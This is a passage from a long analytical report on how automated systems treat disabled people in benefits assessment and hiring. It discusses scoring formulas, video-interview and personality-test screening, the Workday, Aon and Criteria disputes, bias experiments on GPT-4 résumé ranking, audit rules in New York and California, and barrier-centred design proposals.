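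The appeals do not show that a formula would do better either. PIP already turns points into an award by simple arithmetic, so most disputes are about the points. When a tribunal changes them, usually three people have disagreed with an earlier human judgement after hearing from the claimant and sometimes seeing new evidence. This suggests that assessors need more time and better information. People will also choose the scores under the Australian plans, and fixing the calculation will not correct an assessor who gives a 1 where a 3 would be right.

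### Treating like cases alike

Supporters of fixed scoring can reply that it at least treats like cases alike. Two people with the same needs should not get different budgets because one had a more generous planner. This is a serious argument, and inconsistent planning harms the people who get smaller budgets.

How much consistency helps depends on what it costs in accuracy. Statisticians often measure this with the average squared error, which has two parts:

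average squared error = (average error)² + (spread of the errors)²

Suppose planners' decisions about the same person are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of four hours a week. Their average squared error is 16. A formula gives 20 hours a week to everyone with a particular set of scores. For someone who needs 22 hours, the formula is off by two hours, so its squared error is 4, lower than the planners' average. For someone who needs 26 hours because the local buses are inaccessible, it is off by six hours, so its squared error is 36, more than twice the planners' average.

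In this example, the formula is more accurate for anyone whose real need is within four hours of 20, which may be most people. The example also overstates the planners' accuracy if they often leave the initial package unchanged, as van Toorn suspects, because they then repeat the formula's errors. The formula does worst for people whose surroundings are unusually bad for their impairment, the group the social model is most concerned with.

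As with the individual fairness criterion, whether two cases count as alike depends on what the agency records. If the formula leaves out the buses, it will underfund everyone who needs them by a similar amount. Because this shortfall is consistent, an agency could spot it more easily than one mixed up with differences between individual planners, provided it published what people in different towns could actually do with their budgets.

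## What happens when algorithms screen job applicants?

A benefits agency asks people about their disabilities, but hiring software usually has no field for disability. An impairment can still change what the software records. *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* (Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues, 2022) mentions candidates who need more time to finish a test, who avoid eye contact in an interview, or who have a gap in their résumé after a long illness.

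Disabled applicants did badly long before employers bought screening software. Buyl and colleagues quote an estimate that disabled people are about 41% less likely than others to get a positive response to a job application. At that rate, an employer that responds positively to 100 out of 1,000 applicants without a disability would respond positively to about 59 out of 1,000 equally suitable disabled applicants. A screening tool could narrow this gap, reproduce it or widen it.

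### Video interviews and captions

The applicant with a stammer had no difficulty using the video interview software but lost 12 points because of how it scored pauses. Other applicants cannot use the software properly. Canadian HR Reporter's *Does your hiring AI comply with accessibility law, not just privacy law?* (2026) treats access and scoring as separate problems. Captions would help a deaf applicant follow the questions, but would not stop a scoring model from marking down their speech or facial expressions.

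Telling applicants about the software solves neither problem. Since January 2026, Ontario has generally required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in public job adverts any use of AI to screen or assess applicants. The applicant with a stammer would learn from such a notice that software was involved, but not that it deducted points for pauses.

A complaint from Colorado against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplies a video interview platform, involves both problems. *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (Public Justice, March 2025) announced it on behalf of several civil rights groups. According to the National Law Review, a deaf and Indigenous Intuit employee alleges that parts of her interview for a promotion had no subtitles, and that she asked for human captioning but did not get it. She did not get the promotion,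 and says that automated feedback advised her to "practice active listening".

If her account is right, the feedback described a problem caused by missing captions as a fault in the candidate. HireVue's chief executive denied the claim and said that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI-based assessment in this case. If so, the missing captions could still have been a barrier, but the software would not have scored her.

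### How a personality test can penalise autism

Personality tests usually ask applicants how far they agree with statements about themselves. Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate* gives "I prefer working alone" as an example of a statement that resembles criteria for diagnosing autism. An autistic applicant who answers honestly may answer differently from the successful employees whose responses set the standard, and so score lower without mentioning autism.

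Suppose a test has 20 statements, each worth one to five points, and a pass mark of 70. An applicant gets four points on each of 16 statements and one point on each of the other four, which are about small talk and working alone. The applicant fails with 68 points, but an average answer of three points on each of those four would have raised the total to 76. Whether the applicant should fail depends on the job. Small talk may matter for a hotel receptionist, but it is hard to see why it would matter for someone who checks accounts at home.

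The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, has challenged one widely used test of this kind, the consulting firm Aon's ADEPT-15. Legal Dive reports that the ACLU complained to the Federal Trade Commission in May 2024 that Aon falsely marketed its assessments as free of bias, and that Aon replied that it intends its tools to be fair to everyone. According to the ACLU's *In re Aon Consulting* (2024), the organisation had also filed discrimination charges with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Law360 that vendors tend to ignore disability more than race, gender or age.

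### The complaint against Criteria

On 6 October 2026, the ACLU and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring assessments. The complaint focuses on Emotify, which Criteria markets as a test of emotional intelligence. According to the ACLU (2026), candidates interpret facial expressions and match them to descriptions of emotions.

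The ACLU argues that this closely resembles clinical tests for autism and related conditions. The similarity is clear in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, which psychologists have used in autism research for decades. The test shows photographs of people's eyes and asks which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Autistic adults score lower on average, although many score as well as anyone else.

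The complaint makes two legal arguments about Emotify, which require different evidence. One is that the test may screen out qualified autistic people, which American law forbids unless the employer can show that the test is job-related and necessary. Supporting this argument would require scores from at least one autistic applicant and a description of the job.

The other argument is that the test amounts to a medical examination or a question about disability, which both California and federal law forbid before an employer makes a conditional job offer. This argument depends on whether the test is likely to reveal a disability, not on how autistic people score, so an autistic applicant who passed could still object to having taken it.

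The first argument is closer to the social model because it is about a barrier between a qualified person and a job. The second starts from the medical model, since its objection is that the test detects an impairment. A vendor could answer the second argument by redesigning Emotify so that it no longer resembled a diagnostic test, and still exclude the same people.

The ACLU's announcement includes no response from Criteria and no pass rates for autistic applicants. The ACLU says Emotify "may" screen people out and asks for an investigation, so the effect on applicants is still an allegation. The complaint also raises concerns about other Criteria products, including personality assessments and AI tools for video interviews and supervising tests.

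### Gaps in a résumé

Software that ranks résumés compares each one with the job description or with the résumés of past hires, and puts the closest matches at the top. A recruiter with 300 applications may read only the first 30. An applicant who took 18 months off for cancer treatment might lose points for the gap, for having fewer years of experience, or for skills that look out of date.

A small loss of points can keep an applicant from being considered. If ten applicants fall within each point of the scale, losing three points moves someone down about 30 places, from the top of the list to below the cutoff. The recruiter never reaches that résumé, so the applicant is screened out without anyone having to decide to reject them.

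Removing every mention of illness would not help, because the employment dates would still show the gap. An employer could tell the software to ignore gaps, but having fewer years of experience may matter, especially for senior jobs. The employer therefore has to decide whether the job requires seven years of experience in total or the last seven years without a break.

### Where Mobley v. Workday stands

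The main American lawsuit about hiring software includes disability claims. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and that every application failed. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) recounts that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

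Mobley also alleges that many of the jobs required an assessment or personality test, and that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on these. Judge Rita Lin allowed him to proceed with a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent. At that stage she had to assume that his factual allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the tools had disadvantaged him or anyone else.

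Workday argued that it only sells software, but the judge held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has handed it the job of screening candidates. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be responsible if an employer used it to filter out older applicants.

The judge thought that failing at the screening stage more than 100 times, together with the other allegations, supported an inference of bias. The strength of that inference depends on how often other applicants fail. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. An applicant with a 1 in 13 chance of success each time would have about a 1 in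 3,000 chance of failing 100 times in a row. If the chance of success were 3% each time, that would rise to about 1 in 20.

Many unlucky or poorly matched applicants will therefore have records like Mobley's. The effects of race, age and disability also cannot be separated using his record, since he belongs to all three groups.

A second disability claim comes from Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma. HR Dive (2026) reports that Judge Lin dismissed it on 6 March 2026 because it contained "no factual allegations" about how the tools discriminated against people with physical disabilities. Three weeks later the plaintiffs alleged that the tools use gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. On 22 June the judge allowed the amended claim, without ruling on whether the new allegations were true. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California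 Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she found the allegations fell within the changes she had already permitted.

The lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought it unlikely that screening tools could reveal that someone has cancer or asthma. She may well be right, but a tool doesn't need to detect cancer to penalise someone for the months they spent recovering from it. Workday told Claims Journal, in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), that its technology looks only at qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability". But a career gap is not a protected trait, so the software could still mark an applicant down for one.

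Workday also says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the data from those tests, and on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she accepted that the data was confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. She also declined to order Workday to hand over its customers' data on applicants. She did order it to produce the reports on its own workforce that it submits to the government, but the standard form for these counts employees by sex and by race or ethnicity, not by disability.

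In September the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants, including disabled applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that employers configure the tools differently and make the decisions themselves. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

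Comparing results with and without the software is useful, but this comparison would be more persuasive if it covered applicants in general. Most applications are rejected everywhere, so a few people's rejections will look much the same with or without a biased tool.

| Disability question | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a software vendor be liable for screening out disabled applicants? | The judge has ruled that it can, if employers delegated screening to it |
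| Do personality tests screen out people with depression or anxiety? | Alleged by Mobley; no finding |
| Do the tools penalise medical leave and career gaps? | Alleged by Hughes and denied by Workday; no finding |
| Can disabled applicants sue together as a class? | Undecided; hearing on 9 March 2027 |

More than 15,000 people have joined the case's age discrimination claim, but the court has not yet approved any group of disabled applicants.

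### Experiments with language models

Researchers can test a ranking model by giving it two résumés that differ only in what they imply about disability. Kate Glazko and colleagues at the University of Washington did this in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024). They made six altered versions of one real academic résumé. Each added an award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student organisation, all connected with disability. One version referred to disability in general, and the others to autism, blindness, cerebral palsy, deafness or depression.

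The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare each altered résumé with the original ten times for a research job at a software company. The altered résumé came first in about a quarter of the 60 comparisons, even though it contained everything in the original and more. A model that ignored the additions would have put it first about half the time, and one that gave credit for the award and scholarship would have done so more often.

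The researchers also tried a version of GPT-4 with written instructions to avoid bias against disabled people. It put the altered résumé first in 37 of 60 comparisons. The improvement was uneven. The résumé that implied autism came first in three of ten comparisons, and the one that implied depression came first in only two of ten, the same as before.

The experiment used one résumé and one job, and repeating a comparison ten times mostly shows how consistent the model is. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could mark someone down for a disability-related award, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often this would happen across real applicants. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

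*ABLEIST*, a later study by Phutane and colleagues (2025), tested six language models on 2,820 invented hiring scenarios for harmful ways of writing about candidates, such as presenting a disabled person as an inspiration or a token. Such writing was significantly more common for disabled candidates. The problem therefore did not end with GPT-4, but the study did not measure how often newer models would rank disabled applicants lower.

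Both experiments test for prejudice against a disability that is stated or implied in the text the model reads, which matters to anyone deciding whether to mention a disability scholarship. They do not test what happens to applicants who don't mention a disability but have an unexplained gap in their work history. To test that, researchers would need to change only the dates on a résumé. A lower rank would then be harder to interpret, because an employer could argue that recent experience is relevant to the job.

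### Evidence that AI can reduce bias

In September 2026, the Institute for Employment Studies published *Supporting employers to recruit disabled people and people with health conditions*, a review commissioned by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. It covers evaluations from high-income countries since 1997, and one of its two case studies is about using AI to reduce bias in recruitment decisions.

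The review lists AI among the most promising recruitment practices. According to the review, "inclusive AI prompts", meaning instructions to an AI tool that take account of disabled applicants, can reduce recruiters' negative bias and make their choices more transparent. This is consistent with the improvement Glazko and colleagues got from written instructions. The finding matters because the alternative to software is usually a recruiter, and recruiters produced the 41% gap in responses.

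Only 15 studies of moderate or high quality exist across all these practices. The Institute for Employment Studies found no evidence that these practices lead employers to recruit more disabled people. A recruiter may judge a disabled candidate more fairly and still choose someone else, and a candidate who fails an earlier test never reaches the recruiter.

Two other promising practices in the review are removing identifying information and giving every candidate a standardised interview. Both give recruiters less opportunity to act on prejudice, but neither would help the applicant with a stammer if the standard interview had a timer. An employer could preserve most of the benefit by keeping the questions and scoring standard while allowing different ways of answering.

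### Rules in New York and California

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools every year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 15% of men and 12% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The groups are defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not by disability.

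Local Law 144 addresses disability only through the notice that employers must give candidates, which must explain how to request a different selection process or a reasonable accommodation. The law does not itself require employers to offer a different process. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Enforcement has also been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day and mentions a critical audit by the state comptroller in December 2025. The city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

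California instead applies its existing discrimination law to automated decision systems in employment, through Civil Rights Council regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025. The regulations therefore cover disability along with every other protected characteristic. Under them, a tool that measures reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and an employer may have to provide an accommodation. An online game or puzzle can also amount to an unlawful medical inquiry if it is likely to reveal a disability, which is close to the ACLU's argument about Emotify.

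The regulations do not require an audit, but employers must keep data from the systems for four years. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test, though a weaker one than a legal duty. An employer that wants credit for its tests would presumably have to disclose them, whereas Workday has so far been able to keep its own tests confidential.

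California's approach suits disability better because it can deal with a single person taking a single test, although New York's produces a figure that outsiders can compare. An impact ratio cannot show whether a screening device measures what the job requires, which is the central question about any such device according to former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

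### What would a disability audit measure?

New York could add disability to its list of groups. Suppose a tool selects 30% of non-disabled applicants and 15% of disabled ones, so the true ratio is 0.5. Of 2,000 applicants, 200 are disabled, but only half of them disclose it. If the tool selects disabled applicants at the same rate whether or not they disclose, the auditor will count 100 disabled applicants as non-disabled and get a ratio of 0.51. The error would be larger if, as in the earlier example, people with severe stammers disclosed more often than people with mild ones.

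Adjustments create a bigger difficulty for audits. Suppose an employer selects 30% of nondisabled applicants and lets 80 of its 200 disabled applicants talk to a recruiter instead of using the tool. It selects 24 of those 80, or 30%, while the tool selects 18 of the other 120, or 15%. An audit of the tool would give a ratio of 0.5, because 15% is half of 30%. An audit of the whole process would count 42 of the 200 disabled applicants as selected, or 21%, and give a ratio of 0.7. Both ratios are correct, but only the second includes the effect of the adjustment.

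Neither ratio measures how the 120 applicants would have done if a recruiter had screened them, and both leave out people who gave up because the application form did not work with their screen reader.

A single ratio for disability could also hide a failure for one impairment, like the ten rejections in the earlier example. An audit of Emotify would therefore need to look at autistic applicants separately. If it found a ratio of 0.5 for them, an investigator would still have to find out whether the job involved reading faces.

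## Can a system be built around barriers?

An audit can find that a hiring tool disadvantages disabled applicants, but only after someone has built the tool. Newman-Griffis and colleagues look at an earlier stage, when designers decide what the software is for. They argue that bias against disabled people comes from specific choices that designers could make differently, and is not inherent in AI. If so, a team that started from the barriers disabled people face should build different software.

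### Four design decisions

Newman-Griffis and colleagues divide the planning of a system into four parts:

- The scope is how much the tool does and where people will use it. One tool might pick out evidence in a single note for physiotherapists, while another summarises years of records for all health and social services.
- The data are the information that people collect in those places.
- The use is the tool's part in the decision, including who sees its output and what else they consider.
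- The operational definition is the procedure that turns the data into the output.

Most AI design effort goes into the operational definition. By then, a team's idea of disability has already had much of its effect, because the team has decided what counts as relevant evidence and which records to search.

The main public-sector example from Newman-Griffis and colleagues is a tool for benefits claims. The software searches everything available about a claimant and shows the relevant passages to a human assessor, with links to the original documents. They think it would be inappropriate for AI to decide eligibility directly.

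### One claim under three models

The paper designs the tool three times, once each under the medical, social and relational models of disability. Its version of the social model is interactional.

The relational model comes from the disability scholar Alison Kafer. On this view, people experience disability through their relationships with other people and institutions, and can also organise around it as a political identity. A relational design would therefore take into account who supports a claimant and which services exclude them. *Towards a Social-Relational Model of Digital Disability Classification* (van Toorn, 2022) opens with an example of what such a design has to avoid. A university ethics committee asks researchers to tick one box if a project involves people with physical, cognitive or intellectual impairments or a mental illness, which reduces all their different circumstances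 to a single data point.

| | Medical model | Social model | Relational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Medical records, application forms, expert assessments | Assessments of daily activities, medical records, sensors, the claimant's account of barriers | Health and social services records, social work assessments, the claimant's account of their support |
| What the software looks for | Impairments | Barriers to work and daily life | Services and resources the claimant lacks |
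| What the assessor receives | Medical evidence matched to the eligibility rules | Evidence linking barriers to what the claimant needs | Evidence comparing the claimant's resources with their needs |
| Suggested next step | More medical screening | More self-reported information or a functional assessment | Other programmes that could help |

Suppose a claimant who uses a wheelchair submits a doctor's letter that mentions a spinal cord injury, a broken lift at the nearest station, and a sister who used to drive the claimant to work but has moved away. All three designs would process the letter correctly, but the medical design would highlight the injury, the social design the lift, and the relational design the loss of the sister's help.

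Newman-Griffis and colleagues did not build or test these hypothetical designs, and they knew of no AI system based explicitly on the relational model. They found only limited AI development based on the social model, most of it focused on extracting information about people's functional limitations and barriers.

A lack of data would be the first obstacle to building the social or relational version. If an agency records steps and dropped kerbs only around the homes of people who already receive benefits, it has no such information about someone making a first claim. An agency that records nothing about people's surroundings would have to start collecting that information before anyone could write the software.

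The eligibility rules are another obstacle. Even if the software found that a claimant could not reach a low oven, for example, an assessor for Britain's Personal Independence Payment would have to disregard that finding.

### Asking what a person needs

Other proposals are less ambitious and would fit into existing systems. The simplest is to change the question on the form, so that an employer asks applicants what would help them show what they can do instead of whether they have a speech impairment. The Royal Society's *Disability technology report* recommends a similar change in data collection, from recording people's identity to understanding the specific functional challenges they face.

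A system built around barriers avoids treating disability as a fixed column in a dataset. Two people who stammer can ask for different adjustments, and the same person can ask for different ones in a call centre than in a warehouse.

*Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) describes a technical version. An international standard called AccessForAll provides a common, machine-readable format for people to state their needs and for services to list what they offer. An applicant might list captions and no time limit in their profile, and a platform would look for the closest match. Other tools would help people work out what they need "for a given context and a given goal". Context and goal correspond to e and t in the earlier notation, which a diagnosis leaves out.

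The applicant still has to know what to ask for. A standard list of needs also has fixed fields, so a need that nobody foresaw has no code. And if the employer offers only timed video, the profile will show the mismatch, but someone would still have to make the adjustment.

Asking about needs does not guarantee privacy either. Wald (2021) points out in *AI Data-Driven Personalisation and Disability Inclusion* that anyone whose phone has its screen reader turned on is very probably blind or visually impaired. An employer that receives a request for a screen reader therefore learns much the same thing as it would by asking about the applicant's sight.

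### More than one way to answer

An employer could avoid some of these disclosures by giving everyone a choice. Trewin and colleagues suggest supporting typed input as well as speech, and letting people opt out of having AI interpret them. If every applicant could choose to answer by video, in writing or in a live conversation, the applicant with a stammer could avoid the penalty for pauses without mentioning the stammer. This changes the setting, so it addresses the mismatch more directly than adding another question to the form would.

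The main difficulty is making the results comparable. Suppose fluent speakers who are equally comfortable with both formats score five points higher in writing than on video. The employer could raise the threshold for written answers from 60 to 65. The applicant with a stammer, who scored 56 on video and 68 in writing, would still pass.

The employer should work out the difference between formats from people for whom neither format is a barrier, and it has to persuade enough of them to do both. If it used people who stammer instead, and they typically scored 12 points higher in writing, adding 12 points to the written threshold would cancel the benefit of removing the barrier.

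A choice between two formats will still fail some people, since someone who stammers and has dyslexia may do badly in both. If few others choose writing, recruiters may also start to treat that choice as a sign of disability, so it helps to make writing an ordinary option.

### People unlike the training data

Some disabled people differ so much from the people in a system's training data that its results for them are unreliable. Trewin and colleagues recommend identifying likely "outliers" at the start of a project and including them on the design team and in the tests. At a workshop in October 2018, one participant described a friend who propels a wheelchair backwards with their feet. Wald reports that when developers added a wheelchair user moving this way to a self-driving car simulator, the car ran the simulated person over because it got their direction wrong. An average over thousands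 of pedestrians could have hidden this failure.

Sending unusual cases to a specialised model, such as the recogniser for stuttered speech mentioned earlier, would help with the shortage of examples. But the system has to identify these cases, so people must either disclose an impairment or let the software infer it. Restrictions on using disability data may then apply.

Trewin and colleagues accept that it may be all right to detect a stutter to transcribe speech more accurately, but warn that using the same detector to evaluate a job applicant could be discriminatory and possibly illegal. They want any such inference to be visible to the person, optional and open to challenge. Even with those safeguards, a better speech recogniser would not help an applicant whose time ran out before they finished answering.

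They also propose a manual override for outliers when a model is unreliable. This would cover combinations of impairment, setting and task that are missing from past cases, but it would take up the employer's staff time. If software flagged the most unusual 2% of 1,000 applicants and each review took half an hour, a recruiter would spend ten hours on reviews.

But the people who need the override may not have unusual data. Trewin and colleagues note that a person's data can resemble those of the wrong group. Someone who takes a long time over a test may know the material well but have trouble typing. Many fluent applicants pause because they don't know the answer, so a recording with long pauses might not stand out from the rest. An automatic flag could therefore miss an applicant with a stammer, and the employer would need to let people ask for an override themselves.

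### Personalisation instead of classification

Wald questions whether developers should put disabled people into groups at all. He contrasts classification, which divides people or things into groups, with personalisation, which adapts something to a particular person. The boundary between them is unclear, because a system could personalise by putting people into smaller and smaller groups until each contained one person.

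The source of the information also matters. A tailor can make a suit from measurements the customer supplies. An online shop might instead estimate them from photographs or from what similar customers bought, which is closer to what people usually mean by "data-driven personalisation". The estimates are likely to be wrong for a customer with an unusual body, but the customer's own measurements would still work.

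Wald's most developed example is a phone. He calculates that an iPhone has as many combinations of accessibility settings as there are atoms in the known universe, so nobody could try them all. A single setting, though, can be chosen with a few comparisons. Suppose a phone can read text aloud at five speeds. Comparing every pair would take 10 comparisons (5 × 4 ÷ 2). Wald's procedure starts with the slowest and fastest, then uses each answer to choose the next pair, and never needs more than three.

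An employer could adapt this to interviews by offering unscored practice questions. An applicant might answer one question with a one-minute limit, another with a five-minute limit, and a third with a limit in between. The employer could then compare how the same applicant does under different limits, which records of other people can't show. Practising would take the applicant extra time, and nervousness or increasing familiarity could affect the results.

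Personalisation is less useful for deciding how much help someone should get. A person can tell within seconds whether speech is too fast, but may need months to find out whether a care budget is enough. An agency with limited money also has to compare people's needs, which means classifying people again. Wald suggests that even on the phone, personalisation should start from the settings of people with similar disabilities and let the user adjust them.

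His article offers arguments and examples but does not test a system that makes decisions about people. Duell-Piening, writing in Verfassungsblog, mentions the approach as an alternative to gathering more representative data, but does not examine how it would work in a benefits office. The approach is a good way to make an assessment accessible, but the employer or agency would still have to choose a common standard for judging the answers.

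### Human review on request

Trewin and colleagues want people to be able to inspect and correct the data about them, see which factors most affected a decision, and dispute it. An explanation that listed "pauses: −12 points" would help the applicant with a stammer recognise the problem and give a recruiter facts that the records leave out, such as the reason for the pauses.

Reviewing rejections on request takes fairly little staff time if few people ask. Suppose software rejects 700 of 1,000 applicants and 5% of those rejected ask for a review. At 20 minutes each, those 35 reviews would take about 12 hours, compared with 233 hours to review all 700. Much of that time is saved because people do not ask, and some of them never learn that they could.

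A reviewer also needs the power to change the result. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the Australian Parliament heard evidence in June 2026 about failures in a tool that assesses older people for aged-care funding. Staff could not alter the tool's automated decisions, and critics said this was a major reason the problems got worse. NDIS planning staff may soon be in a similar position.

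### Software that reads a person's own account

All the proposals so far struggle with information that nobody expected. Language models offer a way round this, because they can process an explanation in ordinary words. The applicant with a stammer might write:

"I get stuck on certain sounds, mostly when I can see a timer. Last year an employer let me talk to someone without a time limit, and I was fine."

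A form would probably reduce this to "speech impairment" and "extra time". A language model could instead extract the barrier (a visible timer), the task (speaking) and an adjustment that has worked before (an untimed conversation). The past adjustment is especially valuable because people often know how they got on in other settings, so their accounts can contain evidence of its effect that an employer's records lack.

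A model may be biased in how it treats such accounts. Glazko, Phutane and their colleagues found bias against disabled candidates in their hiring experiments, and a model given more detail about someone's disability has more to be biased about. Neither experiment measured how accurately a model finds barriers in a claimant's account.

An agency could measure accuracy by asking disabled people and experienced assessors to mark the barriers in a set of accounts, then comparing the model's list with theirs. Two figures are useful:

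recall = barriers correctly found ÷ all barriers in the accounts

precision = barriers correctly found ÷ everything the model marked as a barrier

Suppose an account contains ten barriers, and the model marks 12 passages, nine of them correctly. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest favouring recall when a person will review the output, since a reviewer can discard irrelevant passages more easily than notice missing ones. That holds only if the reviewer has time to read the full account, because someone who reads just the 12 marked passages won't see the missing barrier.

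A low rate of missed barriers matters more for people who face several. If a model finds each barrier 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will produce a complete list for 95% of people with one barrier but only 77% of people with five.

The agency would also need to test the model's consistency by running the same account several times and then rewording it. "I can't get past the kerbs outside my house" and "the kerbs are a bit of a nightmare" may describe the same street, but the second sounds less serious. To test for bias, the agency could keep the barriers the same and change the named condition from, say, arthritis to depression. If the model then rated the barriers as less important, the agency would have good reason not to use it for that purpose.

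These tests should include accounts from people who find writing difficult, such as some people with intellectual disabilities or dyslexia. Letting them speak, sign or get help from a supporter would make the process fairer. Claimants can also use language models to write their accounts, which could help those who struggle to express themselves, but if every account becomes equally polished, assessors may start to doubt all of them.

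### Proof and surveillance

A free-text box makes barriers easier to describe, but it may also make claimants responsible for finding and proving every barrier they face. People get used to their surroundings and may not think to mention a shop they stopped visiting years ago. Claimants with a good adviser will probably submit fuller accounts, so the box could recreate the inequality that paid reports cause in the NDIS.

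An agency that doubts a claimant's account of the barriers they face might ask for evidence. Newman-Griffis and colleagues' social-model design includes sensors inside and outside the home, and some people in their scenario use video recorders. Such devices could record how often a lift breaks down or how long it takes to get through a doorway. They could also record visitors, sleep and visits to the toilet, and a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse them.

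The review *The promise and peril of AI for disability health equity* calls for datasets that cover people's environments and care needs as well as biomedical facts. This would give designers some of the information they lack, but where possible, agencies should collect information about places instead of people. A transport authority's log of lift failures could support the claims of everyone who uses the station, without anyone having to wear a sensor. No similar log exists for a manager's impatience or a neighbour's hostility, so evidence of some barriers will still depend on the claimant's word.

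An organisation may be able to process a disabled person's account and still not believe it. Newman-Griffis and colleagues observe that organisations often prefer information from doctors and officials to information from disabled people. Even if a language model summarised a claimant's statement accurately, an assessor could give more weight to a short medical report that contradicted it.

### Who can remove the barrier?

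Even an accurate list of barriers is of little use to someone who can't change them. An employer can switch off a timer the same afternoon, but a benefits officer can't mend a station lift. The officer can award money for taxis, which may be what the claimant needs this month, but the lift stays broken for everyone else who depends on it.

The agency could combine reports and pass them on. If 40 claimants in one town mentioned the same lift, the agency could tell the transport authority how many people had mentioned it and where it was, without giving their names or diagnoses. This would work only if the authority had the money and a reason to act.

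The same question of authority applies inside a company. Recruiters may know that the pauses are the problem but have no access to the scoring settings, which the software supplier controls. A purchasing contract could require the supplier to let recruiters turn off a feature or substitute another format. Without such a clause, the employer might have good information about a barrier but still have to wait for the supplier's next update.

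### What disabled Australians said they wanted

Few of these proposals came from asking people affected by automated decisions. For *Automating Misrecognition*, Scully, van Toorn and Gendera (2025) held discussion groups in Australia, including four groups of six disabled people and two groups of six members of the public who did not describe themselves as disabled. Participants discussed invented cases involving disability support, hiring, child welfare, and the surveillance of an elderly person with dementia. A facilitator changed details during the discussion to see what altered their judgements.

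All four groups of disabled people raised what the researchers call failures of recognition, which hardly came up in the other groups. Participants thought that automated systems did not account for the variety of disabled people's lives and could not use knowledge that did not fit the systems' categories. One woman who had been through an automated assessment said that "none of these questions fitted". Some participants also wanted another person to acknowledge their situation, which a more accurate questionnaire would not do.

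Most participants, disabled and non-disabled, preferred a mixture of people and technology, along with stronger laws and governance. One man thought algorithms could do a great job of collecting information and reviewing documents, but that an assessment needed more understanding of human conditions.

Some disabled participants wanted to remove human decision-makers. One said people missed out on support because a worker at Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments agency, didn't like them. Another said a computer assessment "can't be any worse". Scully and colleagues suspect these views reflect damaging experiences with existing services. That seems likely, but those experiences are also evidence about how human assessors behave.

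Adding a person may not solve the problem, because staff often accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. Experiments also suggest that people sometimes use an algorithm's decision as cover for their own prejudice.

*This robot is dictating her next steps in life* (2025), a related study by a team including Scully and van Toorn, examined how disabled people distinguish "more just" from "less just" uses of technology. Their judgements depended most on how a system affected self-determination, caring relationships and the recognition of people's identities, and on the political and economic reasons for automating. By that reasoning, a woman might accept a sensor she chose so that she could live alone, but object to the same sensor if an agency installed it to justify cutting her support worker's hours.

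The 24 disabled people in the discussion groups cannot represent disabled Australians as a whole, and they reacted mostly to fictional systems. Their responses are better evidence of what designers overlook than of how common each view is. Technical work on fairness focuses mainly on accuracy and equal treatment, but these participants also cared about who had decided to automate and why.

### Canada's standard for accessible AI

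Canada has tried to turn some of these ideas into guidance for organisations. In December 2025, Accessibility Standards Canada published the standard *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2). The agency requires at least 30% of the experts on its technical committees to be people with disabilities. Jutta Treviranus, one of Trewin's co-authors in 2019, chaired the committee that wrote the standard.

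It uses the Accessible Canada Act, which defines disability as an impairment or functional limitation that hinders someone's full and equal participation "in interaction with a barrier". The limitation can be permanent, temporary or episodic, which suits a stammer that varies from day to day. Because the definition includes barriers, an organisation that takes it seriously has to examine its own systems as well as its users. The UN convention's definition is slightly broader, since it covers impairments that "may hinder" participation.

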